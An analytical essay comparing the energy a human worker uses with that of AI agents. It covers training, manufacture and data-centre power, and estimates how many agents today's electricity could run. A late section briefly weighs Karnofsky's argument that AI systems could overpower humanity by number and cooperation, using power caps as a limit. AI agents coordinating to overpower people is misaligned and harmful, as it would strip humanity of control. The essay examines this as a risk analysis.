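Growing, processing, transporting, refrigerating and cooking food takes much more energy than the food contains. A common rule of thumb for rich countries is ten units of fuel and electricity for each unit of food energy eaten, or 38 kilowatt-hours per working day. The table below counts this energy instead of the energy in the food, which came from sunlight.

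*MADP* (2026), a study of automated invoice processing, assumes that an office uses 160 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year and has 10 square meters per worker, which comes to 7 kilowatt-hours per worker per working day. A 30-watt laptop adds 0.24 kilowatt-hours, more than the brain's 0.16, though the office figure may include some of the laptop's energy use.

Twenty years of upbringing at 100 watts take 17,520 kilowatt-hours of food energy, a slight overestimate because small children use less. Spread over the 9,200 working days of a 40-year career, that is 1.9 kilowatt-hours per working day, or 19 kilowatt-hours with the rule of thumb for food supply.

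The widest measure counts all the energy a country uses on a person's behalf. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) gives 88,200 kilowatt-hours a year for the average American. That averages about 10 kilowatts, as much as 500 brains use.

| What the worker's account includes | Energy per working day |
|---|---|
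| Brain, 8 hours | 0.16 kWh |
| Whole body, 8 hours | 0.8 kWh |
| Whole body, 24 hours | 2.4 kWh |
| Whole body, with days off | 3.8 kWh |
| Supplying the food, instead of the food itself | 38 kWh |
| Food supply, office and laptop | 45 kWh |
| Food supply, office, laptop and upbringing | 64 kWh |
| All energy used per American, without upbringing | 383 kWh |

The last figure divides a full year's energy among 230 working days. Ren and colleagues count only the share of energy for the hours a person spends working, which would give 81 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour day.

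The larger figures are also mostly for fuel, while the AI's are for electricity. A fuel-burning power station uses 2 to 3 kilowatt-hours of fuel to make 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a careful comparison with those rows would multiply the AI's energy by about 2.5.

### Spreading out the training

A developer trains a model before it does any work, so the energy has to be divided among all the work the model goes on to do:

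training energy per workday = training energy / total workdays served

According to Ostrovsky's article for Epoch AI, the final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If the comparison counts only household electricity, which Ren and colleagues put at 4,437 kilowatt-hours per person a year, the run used 18 gigawatt-hours. If it counts all the energy Americans use, the run used about 350 gigawatt-hours.

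The larger figure is more plausible because frontier training runs usually last months. At its full capacity of 140 megawatts, xAI's first big data center would use 18 gigawatt-hours in five days and 350 in about 15 weeks.

Ostrovsky reports that final training accounts for less than a quarter of the computing OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai use for research and development. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed records from the Paris lab Kyutai, which provided logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion weights.

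Training the final versions took less than 4% of the computing in those logs. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and the tests for Moshi's research paper and release 11%. Newer designs took more computing relative to the final run. Total computing was about 6.5 times the final run for Moshi's underlying language model, which was fairly standard, and about 40 times for the main speech model.

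Grok 4 is closer to a standard language model, so a ratio of 6.5 is the better guess, which puts the whole effort at about 2,300 gigawatt-hours. That ratio comes from a small lab and may not hold for xAI, but Ostrovsky's figures suggest xAI's ratio should be at least 4.

| Workdays served | Final run only | With research |
|---|---|---|
| 230,000 (1,000 workers for a year) | 1,500 kWh | 9,900 kWh |
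| 10 million | 35 kWh | 230 kWh |
| 1 billion | 0.35 kWh | 2.3 kWh |
| 10 billion | 0.035 kWh | 0.23 kWh |

If a model uses 1 kilowatt-hour to do one workday's worth of work, its running energy equals the energy of its final training run after 350 million workdays. With research energy included, the two are equal after 2.3 billion. Epoch AI estimated from software tasks that OpenAI's output in 2025 equaled 2.4 to 24 million workdays each day. At that rate, a model would reach 350 million workdays in two weeks to five months, and 2.3 billion in three months to 2.6 years. Companies often replace their models within months, so the final run can become a small part of the total while research remains a large part.

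The share of energy that goes to inference gives another estimate of the burden. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) puts inference at about 90% of a language model's lifetime energy, so each kilowatt-hour of running energy would come with 0.11 kilowatt-hours of training energy. If a company used as much energy for research as for customers, the added energy would be 1 kilowatt-hour. At the 8% floor that Josh You of Epoch AI gave for inference at Anthropic, it would be 11.5 kilowatt-hours. The 90% figure therefore seems too high for a leading developer that keeps training new models.

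### Making the chips

Studies of manufacturing usually report carbon emissions, not energy. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) use 150 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for making an Nvidia A100 chip and 2,500 for the server. If eight chips share the server, each accounts for about 460 kilograms. Running a chip at 400 watts on the average US grid emits that much in four months. Tomlinson and colleagues assume a chip lasts a year and a half, so its manufacturing emissions equal 23% of the emissions from running it.

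That fits the range of 10% to 30% that Ren and colleagues cite for servers. Because reliable data are scarce, they doubled the AI's operating emissions to be safe, which would also allow for some of the building's emissions. Using chips longer spreads their manufacturing emissions over more work, but it also keeps less efficient chips running. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that switching to more efficient hardware saves electricity but adds emissions from making semiconductors.

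The next table adds 30% for manufacture, roughly assuming that energy use is proportional to carbon emissions, and spreads the energy used to train Grok 4 over 1 billion workdays. The last three columns divide the AI's energy by three of the worker's energy totals.

| What the AI's account includes | Energy per workday | Ratio to brain at work | Ratio to body all year | Ratio to food supply, office and upbringing |
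|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1.0 kWh | 6 | 0.26 | 0.016 |
| Running and final training | 1.35 kWh | 8 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Running, training and research | 3.3 kWh | 20 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| All of these and manufacture | 4.3 kWh | 27 | 1.1 | 0.07 |

The largest ratio is about 1,700 times the smallest, although the worker and the AI are the same throughout. Converting the AI's electricity to the fuel needed to generate it would raise the ratios in the last column to between 0.04 and 0.17, still well below 1. If a comparison includes the AI's training but only the worker's brain, or the worker's childhood but only the AI's electricity, that choice largely determines the result.

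### Is a childhood a training cost?

In New Delhi on February 20, 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, Sam Altman objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He was speaking at an event hosted by The Indian Express (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), he also called concern about AI's energy use "fair" and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power.

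On the human side, he counted 20 years of food and the evolution of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived and who learned to avoid predators and do science (Business Today, 2026).

Altman is right that the comparison he objects to is lopsided. But Grok 4's final training run used as much energy as the food for about 20,000 upbringings, so his argument depends on how much work the model does afterward. A company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can buy, whereas each person needs a separate upbringing. Twenty thousand people would do about 184 million days of work over their careers. Grok 4 would have to do more than that for its final training run to use less energy per workday than the food for an upbringing. If research is included, it would have to do more than about 1.2 billion days of work.

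Counting the energy that went into human evolution doesn't favor either the brain or AI accelerators. Language models learn from what people have written, so they depend on human history as much as a new employee does.

Olin-Ammentorp finds that a person using 100 watts consumes about 22,000 kilowatt-hours in 25 years, as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. He still sees an "extreme divide" in efficiency, because the brain has 10,000 to 100,000 times as many synapses as that model has weights. He concedes that the gap may look inflated, since he counts every synapse as taking part in the learning.

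His other contrast, which matters more for a job, is that people keep learning while they work, retaining new facts within seconds and building skills over months. An employee who learns a client's preferences on Monday can use them on Tuesday. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so its operator has to supply the same information again in its context or pay for more training. Agents therefore use some energy rereading things a person would remember. But once a developer has retrained a model, every copy has the new skill.

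The strongest reply to Altman is that people exist and eat whether or not they work. Parents don't raise children to supply labor, and a life isn't an input to production as a training run is. Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, had objected to such comparisons before Altman spoke. "Humans are more than just the work that they do," she says in Techopedia's *Are AI Systems More Energy Efficient and Sustainable than Humans?* The article adds that people have a right to use resources and can't be switched off like machines.

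Ren and colleagues defend counting the footprint of a worker's whole life, at least during working hours. They argue that an employer rents part of a person's life, typically 40 hours a week, and pays a salary that supports all of it, not just the calories burned in typing. They say environmental accounting should follow the same principle. This is a reasonable way to decide how much of a worker's footprint an employer should answer for, but a poor guide to how much of it the employer would save by replacing the worker, because the worker would still heat a home and eat.

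Ordinary environmental accounting is narrower. *Life Cycle Assessment of the Athena X-ray Integral Field Unit* (2024) estimates the footprint of an instrument for a European space telescope, including the labor of 263 full-time staff at a French research institute. It counts their offices, laptops and commuting, but not their homes or upbringing.

### Average and marginal energy

López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of life-cycle assessment that help to settle this argument. An attributional assessment divides up existing impacts, while a consequential one predicts what will change when a product enters the market. Applied to energy, the attributional method gives an average, the total energy divided by the work done, which shows how much of society's existing energy use belongs to a given job. The consequential method gives the marginal energy, the change caused by doing one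 more workday of a job with AI, which shows whether giving that job to AI would raise or lower energy use.

An average can include the energy used to raise a worker, but the marginal energy of upbringing is zero because automating the job doesn't recover energy already used. Likewise, a company has already used the energy for the final training run by the time it releases a model. Another workday of AI on otherwise idle chips takes only the energy to run them. Over several years, though, enough extra demand leads companies to buy more chips and train larger models, so a long-run estimate should include research and manufacture.

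How much energy the worker saves depends on what they do next. GLM 5.2 saved an expert 1.64 hours on an average task and used 119 watt-hours. A 30-watt laptop would use about 49 watt-hours in that time. If the expert stays at the desk and does something else, the laptop keeps running and the AI's electricity adds to the total.

If the job disappears and the employer gives up the desk, the saving is much larger. The French institute's staff traveled about 780,000 kilometers to work in gasoline, diesel and gas cars. If that was over one year, each person averaged 13 kilometers per working day, which takes about 8 kilowatt-hours of fuel at 0.6 kilowatt-hours per kilometer. Including 7 kilowatt-hours for the office, automating the job could save 15 kilowatt-hours a day and add 1 kilowatt-hour. But most people who lose a job look for another, and a new job would bring back the office and the commute.

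Adding AI to the economy may increase total emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE-2023, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In its projection under weak climate policy (a carbon price of $6 a ton in 2020, rising 2.5% a year), AI's uses reduce some emissions, but the rapid growth of computing hardware adds more. This result depends on how quickly that hardware becomes cleaner, which nobody knows, and would change under stricter policy. The projection also includes the effects of economic growth, which a comparison of one worker with one AI leaves out.

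### Why emissions studies disagree

Tomlinson and colleagues reached a result far more favorable to AI, estimating that ChatGPT and BLOOM, an open language model, emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent per page of text than a human writer. They assumed a writing speed of 300 words an hour, based on Mark Twain's output, so a 250-word page took 50 minutes. They attributed to the writer 50 minutes' worth of the average resident's yearly emissions, which was 1,400 grams in the United States and 180 in India, compared with 2.2 grams for ChatGPT's page.

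Training made up 1.84 of those 2.2 grams. That figure is the 552 metric tons from training GPT-3 divided by 300 million queries, assuming OpenAI retrained the model every month. With a hundredth as many queries, training alone would add 184 grams per query, slightly more than the Indian writer's total for a page.

Ren and colleagues used a narrower boundary, comparing the energy used by Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, with a person's home electricity use. They left out the model's training and the person's education. Writing a 500-word page took 0.85 kilowatt-hours for an American and 0.02 for the model, a ratio of 44. For an Indian resident, the ratio was 3.4. Including all of an American's energy use would have raised the American ratio to about 860.

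In this case, the AI uses less energy than even the brain alone. At 300 words an hour, the brain uses 33 watt-hours to write the page, while the model used 20. The AI keeps this advantage only if its first draft is good enough, since a second would bring its total above the brain's. Ren and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B-it, a very small model, which used about 1% of the energy. Neither study measured quality, so the results don't show whether Gemma's page was usable.

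Tomlinson and colleagues left out revision because both human and AI drafts need it. If an American needs ten more minutes to revise the AI's page than the human's, their method adds about 285 grams of emissions to the AI's total. Including the minute or so they allow for writing the prompt and waiting, writing the page by hand then causes only about 4 times the emissions of using AI, instead of more than 600 times.

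The same problem affects office work. *MADP* assumes that the AI needs two queries per invoice at 0.5 watt-hours each, plus 50% for the data center, which produces about 0.45 grams of carbon dioxide. It assigns an office worker 3.5 kilograms a day, including commuting. A clerk would have to process 7,800 invoices a day to match the AI's emissions per invoice. But if a person spent a minute checking each of the AI's invoices, that minute would account for about 7 grams, 16 times the AI's own emissions.

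The comparison can have the opposite result for programming, because code that fails its tests needs another attempt, which takes more energy. Caseymilkweed's cost figures for software tasks imply about 6 kilowatt-hours per workday on H100s. The table compares that figure with three counts of a programmer's energy, first assuming every attempt succeeds and then assuming the 25% success rate that OpenAI's agents had on complex inference code.

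| What the programmer's account includes | Programmer's energy per day | AI's ratio, every attempt succeeds | AI's ratio, one in four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.24 kWh | 25 | 100 |
| Laptop and office | 7.2 kWh | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Eight hours' share of all energy used per American | 81 kWh | 0.07 | 0.3 |

If we count only the programmer's laptop, AI uses 25 to 100 times as much energy. If we count all the energy an American uses during those hours, AI uses less, even after we convert its electricity to fuel. If we include the office, whether AI uses more depends on how often the code works. On a GB300, at 0.33 kilowatt-hours per workday and with every attempt successful, AI would use only 1.4 times as much energy as the laptop.

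## How many AI workers could the electricity supply run?

The AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at full power, including the power used by the rest of their data centers. Half of that power, if used for inference, can keep about 300 million agent sessions open at once on Nvidia's GB300, or 16 million on the older H200. Measured by finished work instead, the same electricity would yield 18 million workdays of output a day, at 20 kilowatt-hours per workday-equivalent.

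### How much power AI uses now

Epoch AI calculated the 30 gigawatts from sales records. It multiplied the number of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the data center. The chips account for 11.8 gigawatts, according to Business Today (2026), which covered a Stanford report with nearly the same total. New York State's demand peaks at about 31 gigawatts and the Netherlands' at 19.

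The chips would draw thirty gigawatts only if they all ran at full power at once, which they don't. A count of sales also includes chips not yet installed and some already retired. Epoch AI had only partial data for the last quarter of 2025 and extrapolated the rest.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) starts from electricity use instead. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), and use at AI-focused sites will triple by 2030. Enlit, an energy-industry news site, reports that AI-focused sites will use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies about 155 in 2025. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 18 gigawatts, or 60% of Epoch AI's 30. Many of the chips arrived during the year, which explains part of the gap.

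Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* (November 2025) gives a much lower figure, about 5 gigawatts for AI's power use in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Three-quarters of 30 gigawatts would be about 22, and idle chips can't explain a gap that wide. The 30-gigawatt total is more credible because it is based on chip sales and the IEA's estimate is of the same order.

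Capacity has grown quickly since. Dylan Patel heads SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centers by satellite and through local filings. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), he expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts during the year. If he was right, the world total will reach at least 50 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and every worker count based on 30 gigawatts will rise by at least two-thirds. He also expected Anthropic and OpenAI to grow from 2–2.5 gigawatts each to 5 or more.

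Forecasts for 2030 differ partly because some measure average use and others measure the capacity that sites will need.

| Forecast for 2030 | Electricity | Power |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centers worldwide | 950 TWh | 108 GW on average |
| IEA, AI-focused data centers worldwide | 465 TWh | 53 GW on average |
| Epoch AI, US AI data centers if trends continue | — | up to 100 GW of demand |

Ostrovsky, who gives the 100-gigawatt figure, notes that all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. The Epoch AI and IEA forecasts are closer than they look. If AI sites use 60% of their capacity on average, the IEA's 53 gigawatts implies 88 gigawatts of capacity worldwide, and a three-quarters US share would be 66 gigawatts. Most of the remaining difference arises because Epoch AI extended a trend, while the IEA concluded that equipment shortages make the fastest growth before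 2030 less likely.

### Counting agents on 30 gigawatts

Two corrections turn the power of the whole chip fleet into a number of agents:

N = P × i × u / w

P is total facility power, i is the share used for inference, u is the load factor (the average share of that capacity in use), and w is facility power per agent.

The best evidence for i is about OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put inference at 44%. Setting i to one half is therefore reasonable for OpenAI, but less certain for other companies.

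If P is 30 gigawatts and i is one half, 15 gigawatts are left for inference, or 360 million kilowatt-hours per day. A well-tuned GB300 agent draws roughly 50 watts of facility power, and an H200 agent draws about 960 watts.

| Assumption | Full load | 60% load |
|---|---|---|
| 50 W per agent | 300 million agents at a time | 180 million |
| 960 W per agent | 16 million agents at a time | 9 million |
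| 20 kWh per workday-equivalent | 18 million workdays a day | 11 million |

The 60% figure comes from comparing the IEA's average with Epoch AI's capacity. It falls within the 30% to 70% of potential token output that real systems achieve, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring inference as a form of industrial production. The calculations below assume full load, so their results are upper limits.

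The 50-watt figure is a compromise between measured and rated power. The 30 gigawatts are based on rated power, so a stricter estimate would use the GB300 agent's rated 61 watts, which gives 246 million agents.

If an agent does an hour of human work in every hour it runs, 300 million agents would do 900 million eight-hour workdays every 24 hours, 50 times the 18 million in the table. The estimates of 300 million agents and 18 million workdays could both be right only if each agent took eight hours to do about ten minutes of human work. More likely, the estimate of 20 kilowatt-hours per workday, which comes from the prices of large closed models, is too high for a GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 1 kilowatt-hour per workday, the same electricity would power 360 million workdays a day.

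AI can work every day of the year, while a full-time employee works about 230 days, so AI that does 18 million workdays of work each day would match the output of 29 million full-time employees. If each workday takes only 1 kilowatt-hour, the same electricity supply could match the output of 570 million.

### What the real mix of chips could run

The world's AI chips are a mix of more and less efficient models. The GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, together with the rest of their data centers, need about 11 gigawatts, or 37% of the total for all AI chips. If half of that 11 gigawatts goes to inference at 50 watts per agent, it can run 110 million agents. If all the other chips are as inefficient as the H200, the 9.5 gigawatts they use for inference can run only another 10 million.

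That makes 120 million agents, more than nine-tenths of which use only a little over a third of the power. Averaging the wattages first would be a mistake, because the power-weighted average of about 626 watts per agent would give only 24 million agents.

The mix could do better than this estimate, because operators can keep older chips for short chats and small models, which they handle well. Google's TPUs, which also work in large linked groups, may be closer to the GB300 than to the H200. But the estimate treats the GB200 as equal to the GB300, although its racks have a third less memory for agents' contexts.

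Token output provides a separate check. Epoch AI calculated that the GB200s and GB300s could produce 6 billion tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of input per request. Half of that output is enough for 86 million sessions at 35 tokens a second each. This is close to the 110 million estimated from agent power, even though one figure comes from a benchmark and the other from chip specifications and the design of a different model.

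Both depend on the model and the context. For inputs of 128,000 tokens that the chips must process from scratch, the same method gives 7 million sessions. If every agent drew 1,250 watts, as a fast Kimi K3 session did on the GB300, 15 gigawatts would run 12 million agents, fewer than the H200 figure.

The five developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at over 15 million, which gives the five about 40%. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share. Much of the remaining computing capacity does other work for now, and switching it to agents would mean giving up that work.

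Combining the two token-based methods in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce gave a central figure of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. If all the world's chips did as much work each, they would equal 95 million workers, with a range from 5 million to 4 billion. Knowing the power supply more precisely would hardly narrow that range, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how much work a token does.

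### Power for a billion workers

The calculation can also start from a number of workers. The EA Forum model, the source of the 20 kilowatt-hours, puts the electricity for one billion worker-equivalents at about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, which implies around 250 working days:

1 billion workers × 250 days × 20 kWh = 5,000 TWh

The model's author puts this at about 15% of the world's electricity, based on a total of 32,000 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts 2025 consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours, which makes the share 17%. The average power is 570 gigawatts, 38 times the 15 gigawatts in the worked case. In the model, AI equal to the entire human workforce would use 20,000 terawatt-hours a year, and AI equal to five times the workforce would use 100,000.

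These totals rise in proportion to the number of tokens in a workday and the energy each token takes. The table shows the effect of both for a billion workers, with one column using the EA Forum model's energy per token and the other using Couch's.

| Tokens per workday | At 1,680 Wh per million tokens (EA Forum) | At 69 Wh per million tokens (Couch) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 420 TWh | 17 TWh |
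| 7 million | 2,900 TWh | 120 TWh |
| 12 million | 5,000 TWh | 210 TWh |
| 30 million | 12,600 TWh | 520 TWh |
| 140 million | 59,000 TWh | 2,400 TWh |

The range for real analyst work is 7 to 30 million tokens. Within that range, a billion workers would need between a tenth and almost half of the world's electricity at the EA Forum model's energy per token, but less than 2% at Couch's. The model's original assumption was 140 million tokens, at which a billion workers would need twice the electricity the world uses.

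Patel's figures for Anthropic suggest that the true value is between the columns. He estimated that $60 billion of extra revenue would require $40 billion of computing, or about 4 gigawatts of inference capacity. Running at full power all year, that capacity would use 35 terawatt-hours, or 580 watt-hours per dollar of revenue, compared with 1,200 in the EA Forum model and 75 from Couch. A workday of 12 million tokens at $1.40 per million would then take about 10 kilowatt-hours, and a billion workers would use 2,400 terawatt-hours a year. The real figure should be lower, because capacity never runs at full power all year, but 1 kilowatt-hour per workday may still be several times too low for the leading closed models.

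Tokens per workday may also rise as AI takes on longer jobs. An eight-hour task needs more planning, checking and rereading than eight separate one-hour tasks, so it can use more than eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

The EA Forum post considers a scenario in which AI does half the work of the human workforce by 2030. It assumes that world electricity generation grows by 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, adding 4,000 in four years. Under the post's model, AI would need 11,000 terawatt-hours at 15 million tokens per workday. The post concludes that average use would have to stay around 10 million tokens, but that would still take over 7,000 terawatt-hours. If electricity use is proportional to tokens, the added 4,000 terawatt-hours would support about 5.5 million tokens per workday.

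The assumed growth is realistic. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output alone will rise by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. But the IEA also expects consumption to grow by about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year to 2027, partly because of industry, appliances, cooling and electric vehicles. AI companies couldn't take all the new supply unless they outbid these other customers or the supply grew faster.

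Electricity supply largely stops being a limit if each workday takes less energy. If half of the IEA's 465 terawatt-hours for 2030 went to inference, it would support 46 million worker-equivalents at 20 kilowatt-hours per workday and 930 million at 1 kilowatt-hour. The IEA's forecast depends on heavy use of agents. Kauf (2026) points out in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that data centers already use enough electricity to generate more simple text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

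### Is power the limit?

*Position* describes a data center's token output as the lower of two ceilings, multiplied by utilization:

tokens per second = min(computing power / computing per token, electric power / energy per token) × utilization

Suppose an operator has 1,000 GB200 racks running Kimi K2.6. At Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens a second per rack, the chips could produce 400 million tokens a second. The racks and their supporting equipment need 216 megawatts. If the grid connection supplies only 150 megawatts, output can't exceed 278 million tokens a second, and buying more racks wouldn't raise it. Reducing the energy per token by a tenth would raise that limit by 11%. With a 300-megawatt connection, the chips would limit output instead, and some of the power would go unused.

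Electricity is a small part of the cost in either case. Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year. Running it constantly takes about $530 million of electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, or $1.3 billion at 15 cents. At the lower price, doubling the cost of electricity would add only about 5% to the rent. Patel has seen AI companies agree to pay $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to provide, so buyers this short of computing could easily pay the extra 5%.

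Even a cheap input can delay a project if it can't be delivered in time. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, alongside memory and the advanced packaging that joins chips. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, including solar and wind farms, storage and large customers such as data centers.

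Developers can avoid the queue by generating power on site. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects planned for American data centers. But the IEA's satellite tracking indicates that only about a fifth have started clearing land or building, and the agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030. A site that depends on its own turbines needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. Those turbines come from the same overbooked factories.

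The obstacles can combine, as they did at one campus in New Mexico. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how Oracle and its developer planned two gas-fired power systems, each just under the pollution threshold for stricter permitting. State regulators doubted that the plants would stay under it, ordered a hearing and received about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029.

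Yet the same article argues that such delays have barely changed the total. SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1% over six months, and its forecast for rented space changed by less than 5%. News reports that half of the year's capacity was in trouble relied on another firm's count of 12 gigawatts due in 2026, with only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone.

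SemiAnalysis says most of the canceled projects were never likely to happen. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator had requests from large customers for over 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand, and SemiAnalysis attributes 311 of those gigawatts to phantom data centers. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but its account of individual sites is specific enough to check. The long queues are therefore poor evidence of how much real demand is waiting for power.

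### Power against chips

Opinion on whether chips or power will run short has changed more than once. In March 2024, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros) described AI as limited by data centers rather than chips. Two years later, Patel named chips, memory and power as the three bottlenecks but argued that expanding power in the United States would not be a problem. He expected the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML's supply of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to print advanced chips.

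According to a summary of *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute*, it takes 3.5 EUV machines to make a gigawatt of AI chips, and output of the machines is about 70 a year, rising to 100 by 2030. At that ratio, 70 machines are enough for 20 gigawatts of chips and 100 are enough for 29. Machines from earlier years add to this capacity, but chips for phones and other computers use some of it. Memory chips are already in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

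Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposite view. According to Gamble's *Stop talking just about GPUs*, he expects the industry to resolve its chip bottlenecks in two or three years and worries more about energy, especially a shortage of plumbers and electricians. The Carnegie Endowment also sees grid capacity, permitting and political opposition as tightening constraints in the United States. The EA Forum post suggests that AI companies' interest in nuclear plants and orbital data centers makes sense only if they expect inference to need far more power than public forecasts assume.

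Epoch AI has argued since 2025 that people overrate the problem of powering AI. Ostrovsky reasons that a company willing to pay for the chips will probably pay for the power too, since the chips cost so much more. American electricity generation and demand have both been flat for decades, which is why prices have hardly changed after inflation. When xAI needed power quickly, it used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days, though nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby Memphis neighborhoods then spiked.

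Ostrovsky also describes a way to get more from the existing grid. Utilities build for a few hours of peak demand each year. If data centers cut back during those hours, enough to reduce their annual consumption by 0.25%, the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. That reduction is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. He concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Expensive chips lose money when idle, and training runs can't always be paused.

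Problems with fuel supply could still upset these plans. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the IEA calls the Hormuz crisis the largest energy shock in history. An April summary in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* predicts that a long crisis could slow data-center construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf, but probably wouldn't derail the buildout.

The evidence so far supports Epoch AI's view for the United States as a whole. OpenAI's capacity tripled to 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and tripled again to 1.9 in 2025, and the capacity of the largest single site has been doubling every ten months. Power shortages have delayed particular sites but haven't noticeably limited the national total, while memory is scarce everywhere. Power would be more likely to limit a much faster expansion, such as AI doing half of the world's work by 2030, because turbine factories and transmission lines take years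 to build at any price.

The answer also depends on the country. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American generation and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. A country with a small grid could run out of power for AI workers long before the world does, though its companies could still rent agents from data centers abroad.

### Demand is growing faster than supply

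Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce, for a model of fixed size, grows about 3.4-fold a year. Demand appears to grow about tenfold a year, based on the tokens Google processes and on an estimate for all providers, which puts the total at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. These counts include input as well as output, and nobody knows how much of the growth comes from small models.

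Epoch AI also estimated demand from the heaviest users. Some of Apple's software engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it that heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The GB200s and GB300s could supply about 6 billion a second at 25,000 tokens of input. If demand grows 10 times a year and supply 3.4 times, demand would catch up in about five months from the high estimate and in a little over three years from the low one.

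Demand can't exceed supply for long. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from the largest models to rise, which would push everyday users toward smaller models and reserve the largest for work that justifies the price. The number of AI workers would then depend on both the number of chips and what employers will pay. A company would stop running ten agents to get one useful result, so the amount of finished work could grow faster than the number of agents.

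### What a power cap would limit

Karnofsky's argument that AI systems could overpower humanity depends partly on how many there are. To outnumber people, there would have to be more than 8 billion agents, which would need over 400 gigawatts at 50 watts each. That is about an eighth of the world's average electricity use and 27 times the 15 gigawatts in the worked case. A limit on electricity would therefore keep these agents outnumbered by people for years, unless they became much more efficient.

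A cap on the number of AI agents would limit their number more than their total output, because an operator can run fewer agents at a higher speed. For about the same electricity, 300 million agents running at 30 tokens a second would produce as much as 900 million running at 10.

Quality depends even less on power. A better model that draws the same 50 watts wouldn't change the number of workers, but it could finish much more work, because more of its attempts would succeed and it could do jobs that earlier models always failed. Karnofsky's argument also requires the agents to cooperate, which the count doesn't measure.

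The cap would weaken as chips and models improve. If power per agent fell from 50 watts to 25, the same 15 gigawatts would run 600 million agents. A government that limited AI's electricity to keep the number of agents below 300 million would have to halve the limit each time power per agent halved.

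## How fast is the energy per AI worker falling, and how far can it fall?

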